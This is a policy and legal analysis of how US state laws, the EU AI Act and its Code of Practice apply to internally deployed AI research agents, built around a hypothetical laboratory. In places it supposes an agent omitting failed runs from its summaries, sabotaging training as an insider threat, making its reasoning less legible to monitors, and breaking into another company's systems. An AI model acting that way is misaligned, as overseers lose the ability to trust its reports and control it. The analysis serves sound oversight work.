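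If the laboratory's 400 weekly changes came from 40 experiments, the engineers would have six hours to review each experiment. They would still have six hours if the number of changes in each experiment doubled, although they would have more to understand. If the number of experiments doubled, they would have three hours for each. Reviewing experiments rather than single changes therefore gives people more time to think, but it doesn't remove the limit on how much research six people can follow.

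A training run combines all the earlier work. Large runs are few and expensive, and someone has to decide to start each one. If the laboratory started one every 13 weeks, 5,200 changes would have accumulated, far too many to review again. The person deciding could still ask which experiments changed the training data, what their combined effect might be and who can explain each one. A research programme, meaning a whole line of work such as making models better at programming, is broader still. It is worth asking why a company is pursuing a programme, but the answers would rarely expose a mistake in an experiment.

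A duty suited to research would therefore require someone to understand each experiment as a whole before the large training run starts. Individual changes would need only spot checks. With the forum threads, the engineer would have to be able to say before the run how many variants the agent had tried and what the next model might lose. The law would also have to define an experiment itself, or a laboratory could count a year's work as one. Bodkin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet tried their audits, so there is no evidence of how often engineers at a real laboratory could give those answers.

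## What counts as internal deployment

Any duty to understand AI-run experiments would also have to specify which uses of AI it covers. The example laboratory's research agent is internally deployed because it works only for the company that built it. The definition becomes vague when a company moves from testing a model to relying on it, or gives a few outsiders access.

### The definition and its edges

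*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper also require the system to be in operation, performing tasks and producing value for its maker. This excludes systems still in development, which aren't yet ready for work. Pistillo notes that Meta looks only at access, counting models available exclusively to its own personnel.

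None of these definitions depends on how long the internal use lasts. OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Other models never leave the company, and the example laboratory's agent won't either.

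The definitions don't depend on the type of work either, so internal deployment and internal research automation only partly overlap. An unreleased model that checks contracts for a laboratory's lawyers is internally deployed but automates no research. An Anthropic engineer might write training code with a version of Claude that customers can also buy. That is research automation, but the model isn't exclusively internal, so a law limited to internal deployment in the strict sense wouldn't cover it.

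Testing is harder to separate from use. A developer tests a model to learn about it and uses it to get something else done, but one task can serve both purposes. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, it gave staff several saved versions for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and more people adopted them over time. An engineer who used one of those versions to fix a bug also helped to evaluate the model.

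One workable way to distinguish testing from use is whether the company keeps the output. If the example laboratory had its agent write 400 changes, scored them and deleted them all, it would be testing. Once its engineers merge one change into the code that trains the next model, the laboratory is using the agent, even if it also measures how well the change worked. This distinction wouldn't separate safe activities from dangerous ones, because an agent that escapes its controls during testing can do as much harm as one that escapes during use.

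The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, counts a model as internal even if the company lets a few external experts use it. Meta's definition has no such exception. Under a definition as strict as Meta's, a laboratory could take a model out of the "internal" category by inviting one outside tester to use it.

### "Deploy" and "extensively" in the state laws

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving a third party access primarily to develop or evaluate the model, so an outside evaluator could examine the laboratory's agent without making it a deployed model.

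The exception covers work on the model but may not cover work done with it. Suppose the laboratory lent its agent to an outside engineering firm, which used it to write training code for the next model. The firm would be developing the next model, not the agent, so on a literal reading the laboratory would have deployed the agent and would have to publish the report that the law requires at deployment. The laboratory could reply that a contractor working under its direction isn't a third party, a term that isn't in the Act's list of definitions.

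California's SB 53 also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and Kwon and Casper describe the two states' provisions on internal use as nearly identical. Under this definition, the example laboratory hasn't deployed its agent in either state. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, still a bill when Kwon and Casper wrote, also limits deployment to release outside the developer's custody. By contrast, the EU term "putting into service" can include a maker's own use.

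Both states nevertheless regulate internal use. For example, a large frontier developer's published framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper consider this a critical ambiguity because it is unclear when continuing development becomes regulated use.

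In the New York text, "extensively" appears in only one of the ten topics that a framework must cover. The duties to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments, have no such threshold, so the example laboratory couldn't avoid them by describing its use as modest. The word does determine whether the company must review the risks as part of a decision to start using the model, and that review is the step most likely to prevent harm. Because the company writes the framework, it will probably define the word too.

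Illinois also passed a law, SB 315. In a comparison of the state and EU laws updated on 28 July 2026, METR calls it "otherwise quite similar" to California's, apart from such features as annual independent audits and faster incident reports. METR lists no difference in the treatment of internal use, though its summary might omit a small difference in wording. Illinois developers won't need a framework until 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

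### Ways to measure "extensively"

Kwon and Casper ask whether the word refers to the duration or volume of use, the degree of integration, or reliance on the model's output. The answer for the example laboratory depends on which measure applies.

Duration would be the simplest criterion to write into a rule, with a threshold of, say, 30 days. The laboratory's agent works every week and would pass that threshold. But if the company replaced it with a slightly retrained version every three weeks and treated each version as a new model, no version would reach 30 days. The rule would have to count how long AI had been doing the job, whichever version did it.

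The share of staff who use a model would be a poor measure of how extensively a laboratory uses it. Suppose the laboratory employs 1,200 people. The six engineers who review the agent's work are 0.5% of staff, while the 900 people who use a chatbot for email are 75%. This measure would count the chatbot as extensive use, but not the agent that writes training code. The error would grow as automation advanced, because more capable agents need fewer people to direct them.

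Reliance means how much work would stop if the company switched the model off. If the agent writes 400 changes a week and people at the laboratory write another 100, the agent writes 80% of the total, which is extensive on any ordinary reading. But the company does the counting, and the 80% figure is based on counting every change equally, even though one change to the training data can matter more than 50 bug fixes.

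A rule could also define internal deployment by the model's permissions, meaning what it can do on the company's computers. The laboratory's agent can edit code and start jobs, so it would qualify from its first day. An inspector could check this in the company's access settings without judging anyone's productivity. But the company could remove the agent's right to start jobs and write a script that starts any job the agent requests. The agent would then have fewer permissions but the same influence. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover anything that happens at the agent's request without a person deciding on it.

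Kwon and Casper suggest another option, a limit on the total computing that a model uses while it works. They expect this to be harder to game, but concede that it may not match the level of risk. For example, an email chatbot might use more computing than a research agent.

Timing is a reason to measure extensive use by a model's permissions rather than by how much the company relies on it. New York ties the review to the company's decision to use a model extensively, so the company must be able to apply the measure when it decides. It sets permissions at that point and can plan how many staff will have access, but it may not know how much it relies on the model until months later. A sensible rule would require a review before a model receives powerful permissions, and another if the company later comes to depend on a model whose permissions looked harmless. The example laboratory's agent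 would need the first review before it started work.

### Where research automation begins

The simplest kind of AI help in a laboratory is autocomplete, which suggests the next line of code while an engineer types. She has to look at the suggestion to decide what to type next, and the plan is still hers. An agent that runs one experiment chooses the variants and writes the summary, so it can leave out the variants that failed. An agent that leads a project also chooses the experiments, and the person who set the goal may never hear about the ideas it rejected. Stix and colleagues describe a similar range, from light help with staff's own work to virtual workers that take over whole tasks.

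If the law aims to ensure that people understand the research, the important step is from autocomplete to AI that runs a single experiment, because the AI then starts to make choices its supervisor may not see. Autocomplete is still research automation in the broad sense, but such a law could leave it out with little loss. The exception would be an engineer who accepts long suggestions without reading them, since she is effectively supervising an agent.

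The leading companies set their own thresholds much later. In May 2026, Pistillo quoted several from their safety policies. One of Anthropic's is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one covers models that could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI. OpenAI tracks whether a system can accelerate AI research, including by improving itself. Google asks whether AI development is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Under the state laws, companies are expected to review their frameworks at least once a year, so this wording may change.

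Anthropic's entry-level threshold compares a model with a person. The example laboratory's agent would probably fall short of it, because the agent only proposes changes to training code and people do the rest of a researcher's job. Google's threshold depends on the agent's effect on the laboratory's progress, so applying it would require comparing progress before and after the laboratory adopted the agent. METR made this kind of comparison when it assessed Anthropic, and found that the pace had doubled. This would be good evidence that Anthropic had already met Google's threshold, although the word "substantially" is open to interpretation.

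None of the three companies appears to have declared that its models have reached any of these thresholds. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, could not fully automate the entry-level role, but thought it plausible that models with highly effective supporting software were not far from doing so. METR later disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's mid-July 2026 models might have crossed an early warning threshold. OpenAI's "automated research intern" was a research goal, separate from the thresholds in its safety policy.

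METR explains that the state laws make the commitments in a company's published framework binding, and that a company that breaks them can face a fine. A company that sets the threshold in its framework at full automation is therefore bound to very little while its agents run single experiments or lead projects under supervision.

### Why the gaps persist

Kwon and Casper use the term "scope ambiguity" for the uncertainty over words such as "extensively", and they find two other gaps in the US and EU rules. Even if a law clearly covers a system, the required assessment may happen at the wrong time. Suppose the example laboratory assesses its agent in January, then trains it on the company's own code every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the agent may have abilities that nobody considered in January, although no single day's change looked important. The company could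 also copy the agent and adapt each copy to a different job.

The state laws deal with this partly by requiring reports, normally every three months. Between reports, the company's own framework determines when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. California also requires a company to publish any "material modification" of its framework but doesn't define the phrase, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. Companies release public products in versions, which gives regulators natural points for assessment, but an internal agent may have no such points. The start of a large training run could provide one for the successor model, but the agent helping to build that model could keep changing.

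Regulators also lack information about models that stay inside the company, which don't generate the user complaints, tests by researchers or press coverage that public products do. They therefore depend on what the company reports. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which an authority has to know that a company runs a covered system before it can demand documents about it, but would need those documents to find out.

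New York partly breaks this circle by requiring large frontier developers to file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The Act requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state office may ask for more. New York would therefore know about the example laboratory but not necessarily about its agent. Developers also disclose some information to the public voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it described the early internal use of Opus 4.6 in a document published with the model. The example laboratory will never release its agent, so it would have no such occasion to describe it.

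Kwon and Casper offer several explanations for why lawmakers haven't closed these gaps. One is that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their training methods secret, and an authority that collected the details could leak them. Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence shows how much weight a company can give to this concern. Kwon and Casper think the concern is manageable because regulators in other industries already examine confidential information without publishing it. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps inspectors on site.

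Competition adds to the problem. A model that speeds up research is a valuable target for thieves, including foreign governments. To protect it, a company might have to isolate its computers from the internet and check its staff and suppliers, which costs money and slows the work. Because the first company to get such a model working gains an advantage that grows over time, companies have a reason to accept more risk.

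The hardest problem is that the same activity can be both development and use. If lawmakers define regulated use broadly, they may burden ordinary experiments and discourage useful research, but a narrow definition would let a company call almost anything research. Even an inspector who watched the example laboratory's agent all week would still need a legal test to decide whether she had seen research or use.

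## When the EU AI Act applies to models that are never sold

Unlike California's SB 53, the EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment. Whether it covers the example laboratory's agent depends on general terms from product law, such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and on several exclusions for research. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal deployment. His case is strong for the agent as working software but weaker for the model inside it, and the heavier duties would come from the model.

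### Separate triggers for systems and models

An AI model is the trained network. An AI system is the model plus the software that lets it act, such as the tools the laboratory's agent uses to edit code and start jobs. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put one into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing on the market.

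If the Act covered the agent only as a system, the company would owe little more than the weakened AI literacy duty, because the agent is probably not high-risk. If the Act also covered the model, the company would probably owe the extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's guide, *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a model meets the threshold for that category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, although the company can contest the classification. The example laboratory trains models with more than 10^26 operations.

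### The agent as a system

Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The words "for own use" are the best evidence that the Act covers internal systems, because they would be redundant if only supply to others counted. The intended purpose is whatever use the provider intends, so it can be writing training code. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a product is put into service when its end user first uses it in the EU. The laboratory would therefore put its agent into service when someone in Dublin first used it for real work.

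Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU, and Pistillo finds nothing in the Act's definition of a deployer that excludes a company using a system it built. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. His example is a developer outside the EU that runs a research agent there and shares the results with its EU staff, who use them.

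Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing a system on the market. The Act defines that as a first supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's deforestation regulation uses similar words to cover use in a trader's own business. But he doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of "market", and it would leave almost no difference between the Act's two triggers. The case for covering the agent as a system doesn't depend on it.

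### The model inside the agent

Lawmakers left "putting into service" out of the Act's wording on general-purpose models, so a company could reasonably infer that the Act does not cover a model it never sells. Article 3(63) supports that inference, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

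Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Under the recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model needs tools and permissions to do research, so a company that automates research will almost always have built such a system. On this argument, the laboratory placed its model on the market when it put the agent to work in Dublin, and the exclusion in Article 3(63) ended at that moment.

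Recital 97 also limits the duties for models, which should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model only in-house, provided that the work is "not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and does not affect anyone's rights. Pistillo quotes this limit in a footnote but does not address it in his conclusions. The words "in any case" suggest that the limit applies even when the company has built the model into a working system.

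The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) take the same approach. They give examples of placing a model on the market, which the law firm Freshfields lists in full. Most involve giving customers access to the model, for example through an app or a cloud service. The last is using a model in a company's internal processes, but only if those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this condition. Pistillo cites the example as a model "used for internal processes" and omits the condition, which makes the guidelines look more favourable to his argument than they are.

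Neither the recital nor the guidelines settle the question. Pistillo notes that a recital can help interpret a rule, but EU case law doesn't allow it to override one. A company facing a fine could argue that Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention putting models into service and that a recital cannot extend the article to cover it. The guidelines are not binding, and Bird & Bird complain that they quote Recital 97's rule about built-in models without explaining its limits.

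The guidelines do provide another way for the Act to apply, through their definition of a model's lifecycle. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and anything the same company later develops from that run counts as the same model. Bird & Bird discuss this as a benefit for companies, because updated versions of older models keep their extra time to comply, but it could also work against them. If the laboratory sold a restricted chatbot and gave its researchers an unrestricted version from the same pre-training run, then under the Commission's definition the researchers would be using a model that was already on the market. The example laboratory avoids this only if it sells nothing built from the same run as its agent.

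Pistillo also argues that it would make little sense to cover in-house systems built on narrow models while ignoring those built on the most capable ones. This argument holds only if the exclusion removes the whole agent from the Act. If the Act still covers the agent as a system, the company avoids only the duties that apply to models, and lawmakers may have intended that. But Recital 110 lists models training other models among the systemic risks, and that can happen entirely inside a company.

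The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has made the question more pressing. Andrš (2026) opens the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* with the incident and warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. OpenAI's report on the break-in found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If a model can break into another company's systems without ever going on sale, sale is a poor guide to which models can cause harm. That is a good reason to write the law more broadly, but a court could apply the Act to unsold models only if the existing text covers them. If OpenAI was only testing the model at the time, the exclusion for testing might also apply.

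### Is the agent "essential" to the next model?

Under Recital 97, the laboratory is exempt from the model duties only if the agent's work is not essential to any product or service for others and affects nobody's rights.

The laboratory's lawyers could read "essential" narrowly, as covering only processes that must run while the company serves its customers, such as screening every request to a public chatbot with an unreleased model. The agent's work on the next model would not qualify, because it will be finished by the time the company sells that model, and customers can use the model without the agent. The lawyers could add that engineers used to write all the training code themselves and could do so again, more slowly.

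The wording makes both arguments difficult. The recital refers to internal processes that are not essential to providing a product, and does not address how essential the AI is to the process. The laboratory cannot sell a model without training code, so writing that code is essential whether the agent does 80% of it or 8%. A company also normally has to make a product before it can provide it. In a car factory, welding is essential to providing cars even though the robots never leave the factory, whereas planning the canteen's menus with software is not.

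This reading would also be easier to apply, because if the answer depends on the process, the duties begin when the agent starts writing training code for a product. A test based on how much the company relied on the AI would give no clear point at which the duties began as the agent took over more work. Some cases would still be unclear under the process reading. For example, a model that checks contracts for the company's lawyers seems inessential, but one of those contracts might be for the computing that the next training run needs.

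The best objection to the broad reading is that every new product comes out of research, so most research models would count as essential and Article 3(63) would exclude little. That article covers models used for research and development, which is what the agent does. One reply is that the exclusion lasts only "before" the company places the model on the market, and a model the company will never sell has no such date unless putting it to work counts as one. But a court could equally read "before" as "for as long as the company has not". The broad reading would burden few companies, because Recital 97 concerns a company's use of its own general-purpose model, and few companies train one. The broad reading fits the words of the recital better, but no authority has confirmed it.

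Under the rights condition, the Act could apply to the laboratory even if the agent were inessential. An agent that ranked the six engineers by performance would affect their rights as employees. The proposal to drop the forum threads about medical symptoms is a less clear case. If the threads identify people in the EU, the agent handles their health information when it sorts the documents, which may affect their data protection rights. But if handling any personal data were enough, the condition would cover almost every large model, so a regulator would probably look for a more direct effect.

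### Research the Act leaves out

Article 2(6) excludes an AI system or model if its developer built it specifically for scientific research and development and put it into service for that "sole purpose". Recital 25 explains that the Act should respect freedom of science. It distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system goes on the market or into service. It also says that any other AI system used for research should remain under the Act.

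The laboratory's agent would struggle to qualify for the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6), because its job is to improve a model that the company will sell. If the agent runs on a general-purpose model that also helps other staff, science is not that model's sole purpose either. Recital 109 is looser. It excuses people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, which might include someone who uses a general-purpose model only for science. Pistillo thinks that the recital conflicts with Article 2(6) and that the article should prevail. He leaves open whether a system built only for science might be exempt even if the model inside it is not, since the article refers to systems "or" models.

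The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which similarly distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant or a full-size factory. The two categories differ in scale and purpose.

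For AI, Pistillo's examples of scientific work include building a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it, and taking a network apart to see how it computes. Making better use of a company's chips would be product-oriented, as would developing training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems. The laboratory's experiments with the forum threads would be hard to classify, because the test runs are small and controlled, like work at a laboratory bench, but their purpose is a better product. REACH does not appear to rank either scale or purpose above the other.

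A project's scale is a doubtful guide to whether it counts as scientific research. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is enormous, and about 3,000 people signed the paper announcing its discovery of the Higgs boson, but nobody would call it product development. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the same analysis by that AI safety organisation, accepts that the Commission might count AI research on that scale as scientific.

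Purpose is also hard to judge, because the same work can be scientific one month and commercial the next. Suppose a team at the laboratory uses an agent to find out why small models program better without the medical threads, and publishes the answer. A month later the company drops the threads from its next model. If the team had always planned this, the research was product-oriented from the start, but an inspector would have to establish what the team intended.

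Michèle Finck, a legal scholar whom Pistillo cites on the research exemption, draws a parallel with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR favours a broad reading of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work, and does not mention scale. If a court borrowed this reading, the laboratory could describe nearly everything its agent does as scientific. But the reading would be hard to reconcile with Recital 25, because the recital's separate treatment of product-oriented research would then have little effect. The laboratory would still have to show that it had developed the agent specifically for research and used it only for that purpose.

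### Research without a clear end

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. This exclusion concerns work done on an AI system, unlike Article 2(6), which concerns AI systems that do research. The laboratory's work on the successor is therefore outside the Act until the company sells the successor or starts using it, as its work on the agent was until the agent went into service.

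The exclusion for research before sale covers the laboratory's experiments on the successor, but not the agent that runs them, because Recital 25 keeps other AI systems under the Act even when people use them for research. This answers the argument the laboratory might make that the agent's use is exempt because everything the agent does is research on the successor before its sale.

Pistillo notes that it is unclear which stages of development Article 2(8) exempts. They could include planning, pre-training and the later training that refines a model. The phrase "prior to" implies that these stages end before use begins, but automated research can mix development and use. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models and has made their training more efficient. The agent was therefore in use while it was helping to develop the models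 it ran on.

Suppose the example laboratory retrains its agent every night on records of the previous day's work. The company could argue that each version is still in development because the next day's version will replace it. A regulator could answer that development ended on the agent's first day of real work and that nightly retraining does not restart it. The Commission's definition of the lifecycle supports the regulator about the model, since retraining doesn't produce a new model. The definition doesn't establish when a heavily altered agent becomes a new system.

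The moment of first use is even harder to identify when no person decides on it. The agent might train a small model to sort documents, test it successfully and use it that afternoon to filter the successor's training data. Article 3(11) refers to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider intends, but nobody at the laboratory would have known that this system existed. The company could hardly escape responsibility by not monitoring the agent, but the Act's definitions fit awkwardly when an agent decides to use a system.

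### What the Commission has said since

By autumn 2026, neither the European Commission nor the EU's Court of Justice appeared to have decided whether the Act covers a model that stays in-house. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged by the July 2026 Omnibus.

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent companies its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes questions about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models once they are on the market. It mentions no Commission position on purely internal models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links the Act's first enforcement test to incidents at laboratories,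 so the Commission may soon have to take a position on such models.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the Act's rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Duties can therefore apply while a company is developing a model it will sell, but her statement doesn't establish that the rules cover a model the company will never sell.

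More guidance may come. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice, particularly in pre-clinical research and medical product development. Guidance written for drug companies might not clarify how the exemptions apply to an agent that writes training code.

### Dublin and San Francisco

Suppose two of the laboratory's six engineers work in Dublin, four work in San Francisco, and all six use the agent. The company has put a system into service for its own use in the EU, so Article 2(1)(a) applies. Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers in the EU, probably applies as well. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's EU staff could themselves be deployers, but the company is the more natural candidate because the engineers work under its authority. The research exclusion in Article 2(6) does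 not apply because the agent's work is for a product. If writing training code is an essential process, the model duties apply too.

Now suppose that all six engineers are in San Francisco and only the agent's code and charts go to Dublin, where other staff use them to adapt the next model for European customers. The system would fall under Article 2(1)(c), because people in the EU use its output. It is less certain that the Act covers the model built into the agent, because the company hasn't put the agent into service in the EU and Recital 97's rule about built-in models may not apply.

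If the Dublin office only sells the finished successor, the case for coverage is much weaker, because the agent's output is training code, which stays in San Francisco. A regulator would have to treat the successor as the agent's output, and by that logic the Act would cover almost any internal coding tool whose code ended up in software sold in Europe. The Commission's example of essential internal processes might still cover the model, depending on whether the process or only the customers must be in the EU. Pistillo considers it unclear how regulators will interpret "on the Union market".

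The laboratory could therefore weaken the case against it by cutting off Dublin's access to the agent, without changing what the agent does. If it didn't replace the two engineers there, the four in San Francisco would have 24 minutes for each of the 400 weekly changes instead of 36.

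## What the EU requires of developers of the most capable models

If the model inside the example laboratory's research agent counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk that is already on the EU market, the laboratory would owe the Act's heaviest duties for models. It would have to study the harm the model could do and record its findings, but these duties would barely affect whether any of the six engineers understands a change to the training data.

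### Article 55 and the voluntary code

*Article 55* of the AI Act requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack. The duty on systemic risks matters most for research automation because it covers risks from the "development" and "use" of a model as well as from its sale.

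The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, contains the detail. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. A provider can rely on the code to show that it meets Article 55, although following the code isn't conclusive proof.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had signed nothing by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. If a provider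 of a covered model hasn't signed, Article 55 still binds it, but it has to show compliance some other way. From here on, this report treats the example laboratory as a signatory.

### Automated research as a source of risk

An appendix to the code lists potential sources of systemic risk, including a model's capabilities to automate AI research and development, improve itself and evade human oversight. It also lists the level of human oversight and a lack of explainability. Signatories use these lists when they identify risks, so the laboratory would have to consider that six people approve 400 of the agent's changes a week. But it only has to take this into account. It could record how little time the engineers have for each change and conclude that the risk is acceptable.

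Every signatory must also assess four named risks, one of which is loss of control. The code defines this as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and one possible cause is a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models". On a narrow reading of this definition, the laboratory has nothing to report because its engineers can reject any change and stop the agent at any time, even if none of them could explain why the successor behaves as it does.

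The word "reliably" supports a broader reading. An engineer who doesn't know about the agent's 19 failed test runs is choosing a direction based on the agent's own account, and it is hard to call that reliable. Under the code, signatories should also interpret its terms in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. If the AI Office adopted this reading, a lack of understanding would become evidence of a loss of control. The office has not published such an interpretation.

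### Checks during development and use

Measure 1.2 addresses a problem Kwon and Casper identified, in which a company assesses a model once and then keeps changing it. Signatories must assess risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, including before sale. They run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute or access to new tools. They carry out a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and again when something undermines their earlier conclusions. The code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, so the checks would continue while only the laboratory's staff used the agent.

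The laboratory could sensibly set its trigger as the day the agent gains permission to start jobs. However, the code allows the lighter tests to be fully automated, so the laboratory could run them every night on the latest version of the agent without anyone reading any of its proposals. These tests might catch a sudden gain in hacking ability, but they wouldn't show whether the agent leaves failed runs out of its summaries unless someone had designed a test for that.

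For a full assessment, the code requires an evaluation team with technical expertise and knowledge of the particular risk, and suggests indicators such as a PhD or three years of relevant work. The team also needs enough time, and the code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The expertise requirement is the closest the code comes to a standard of human competence, but it covers the people who test what the agent can do and not the engineers who approve what it has already done, who need no particular qualification.

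One of the code's security measures would mean closer checks on the agent's work. The code counts AI models among possible "insider threats", so signatories must guard against a model that sabotages training, for example by checking training data for signs of tampering. An automated scan could do this, but it probably wouldn't flag the removal of the medical forum threads, because the agent proposed that change openly and an engineer approved it.

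### Who decides whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.2, the strongest rule in the chapter, allows a signatory to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first take measures to make them acceptable. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Measure 4.2 would also stop the company from using such a system itself.

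The company decides this by its own criteria. Under Measure 4.1, it defines risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The company also has to justify the tiers and add a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model. It puts all this in a framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted.

Suppose the laboratory's framework treats loss of control as unacceptable only once an agent can run a whole research programme without people. Its present agent, which proposes changes for approval, falls well short of that, so the laboratory could find the risk acceptable without asking what its engineers understand. It could also write a stricter test that required it to stop using the agent if more than one in ten sampled experiments couldn't be explained by its engineers. The code doesn't require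 such a test but would allow it, since tiers may include other suitable metrics alongside capabilities.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that this discretion runs through the whole code. The code lists the steps at which a company must disclose something but lets the company decide what is relevant, so a company can comply while disclosing little. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make value judgements, and to have each developer explain its choices at those points. She prefers this to setting fixed safety standards, which she considers overly optimistic given how fast the technology changes. For the example laboratory, one such point could be how much unexplained AI work it accepts in a training run.

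### What the AI Office gets to read

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they place it on the market. Two items in it concern research automation directly:

- Measure 7.1 requires a description of how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".
- Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

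The AI Office would therefore learn about some automation before it happened. But the laboratory could probably satisfy Measure 7.1 by writing that its agent proposes about 400 changes a week to the training code and that six engineers approve or reject them. This description would be accurate even if the engineers understood none of the changes.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results independently. Because these samples come from tests, officials would see the agent's answers to test problems but not its proposal to drop the forum threads.

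Measure 7.5 is the only reporting rule that requires developers to tell the regulator about a decline in human understanding of a model. A signatory must report material changes that affect how it assesses and mitigates risk. One example in the code is a model whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, has become "less legible by humans". According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released Astra anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and said it would accept no further decline in monitoring. Under the code, a signatory must disclose a decline like this but can go ahead if it still finds the risk acceptable.

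The detailed reports also depend on when a model is placed on the market. If the laboratory did this by putting the agent to work in Dublin, its report was due by that day. A company that didn't think this counted as placing the model on the market would send no report on the agent. The AI Office might then first learn of the agent from the report on its successor, which must give a high-level description of how the company developed that model. By then the successor would already contain thousands of the agent's changes.

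Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report on a model when something materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, such as new tools, further training or a change in how the company uses the model. The company must finish the update before it gives customers a deliberately changed model. For a change that stays in-house, it only has to finish within a "reasonable amount of time". The laboratory could therefore let the agent start merging its own changes weeks before completing the update, although Measure 4.2 would still forbid the new arrangement if the risk were unacceptable. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and in that time the agent would propose about 10,400 changes.

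### Responsibility for the risk

Commitment 8 requires signatories to decide who is responsible for systemic risk. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee risk management while the executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this work and must not also run research. Someone else, usually with an internal audit team, checks whether the arrangements are adequate.

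At the example laboratory, the head of research would be responsible for the agent and would need appropriate resources, including "access to information and knowledge". Like the overseers in Article 14, he would have to be able to obtain information, but he could formally meet his responsibilities without knowing how many variants lay behind any experiment.

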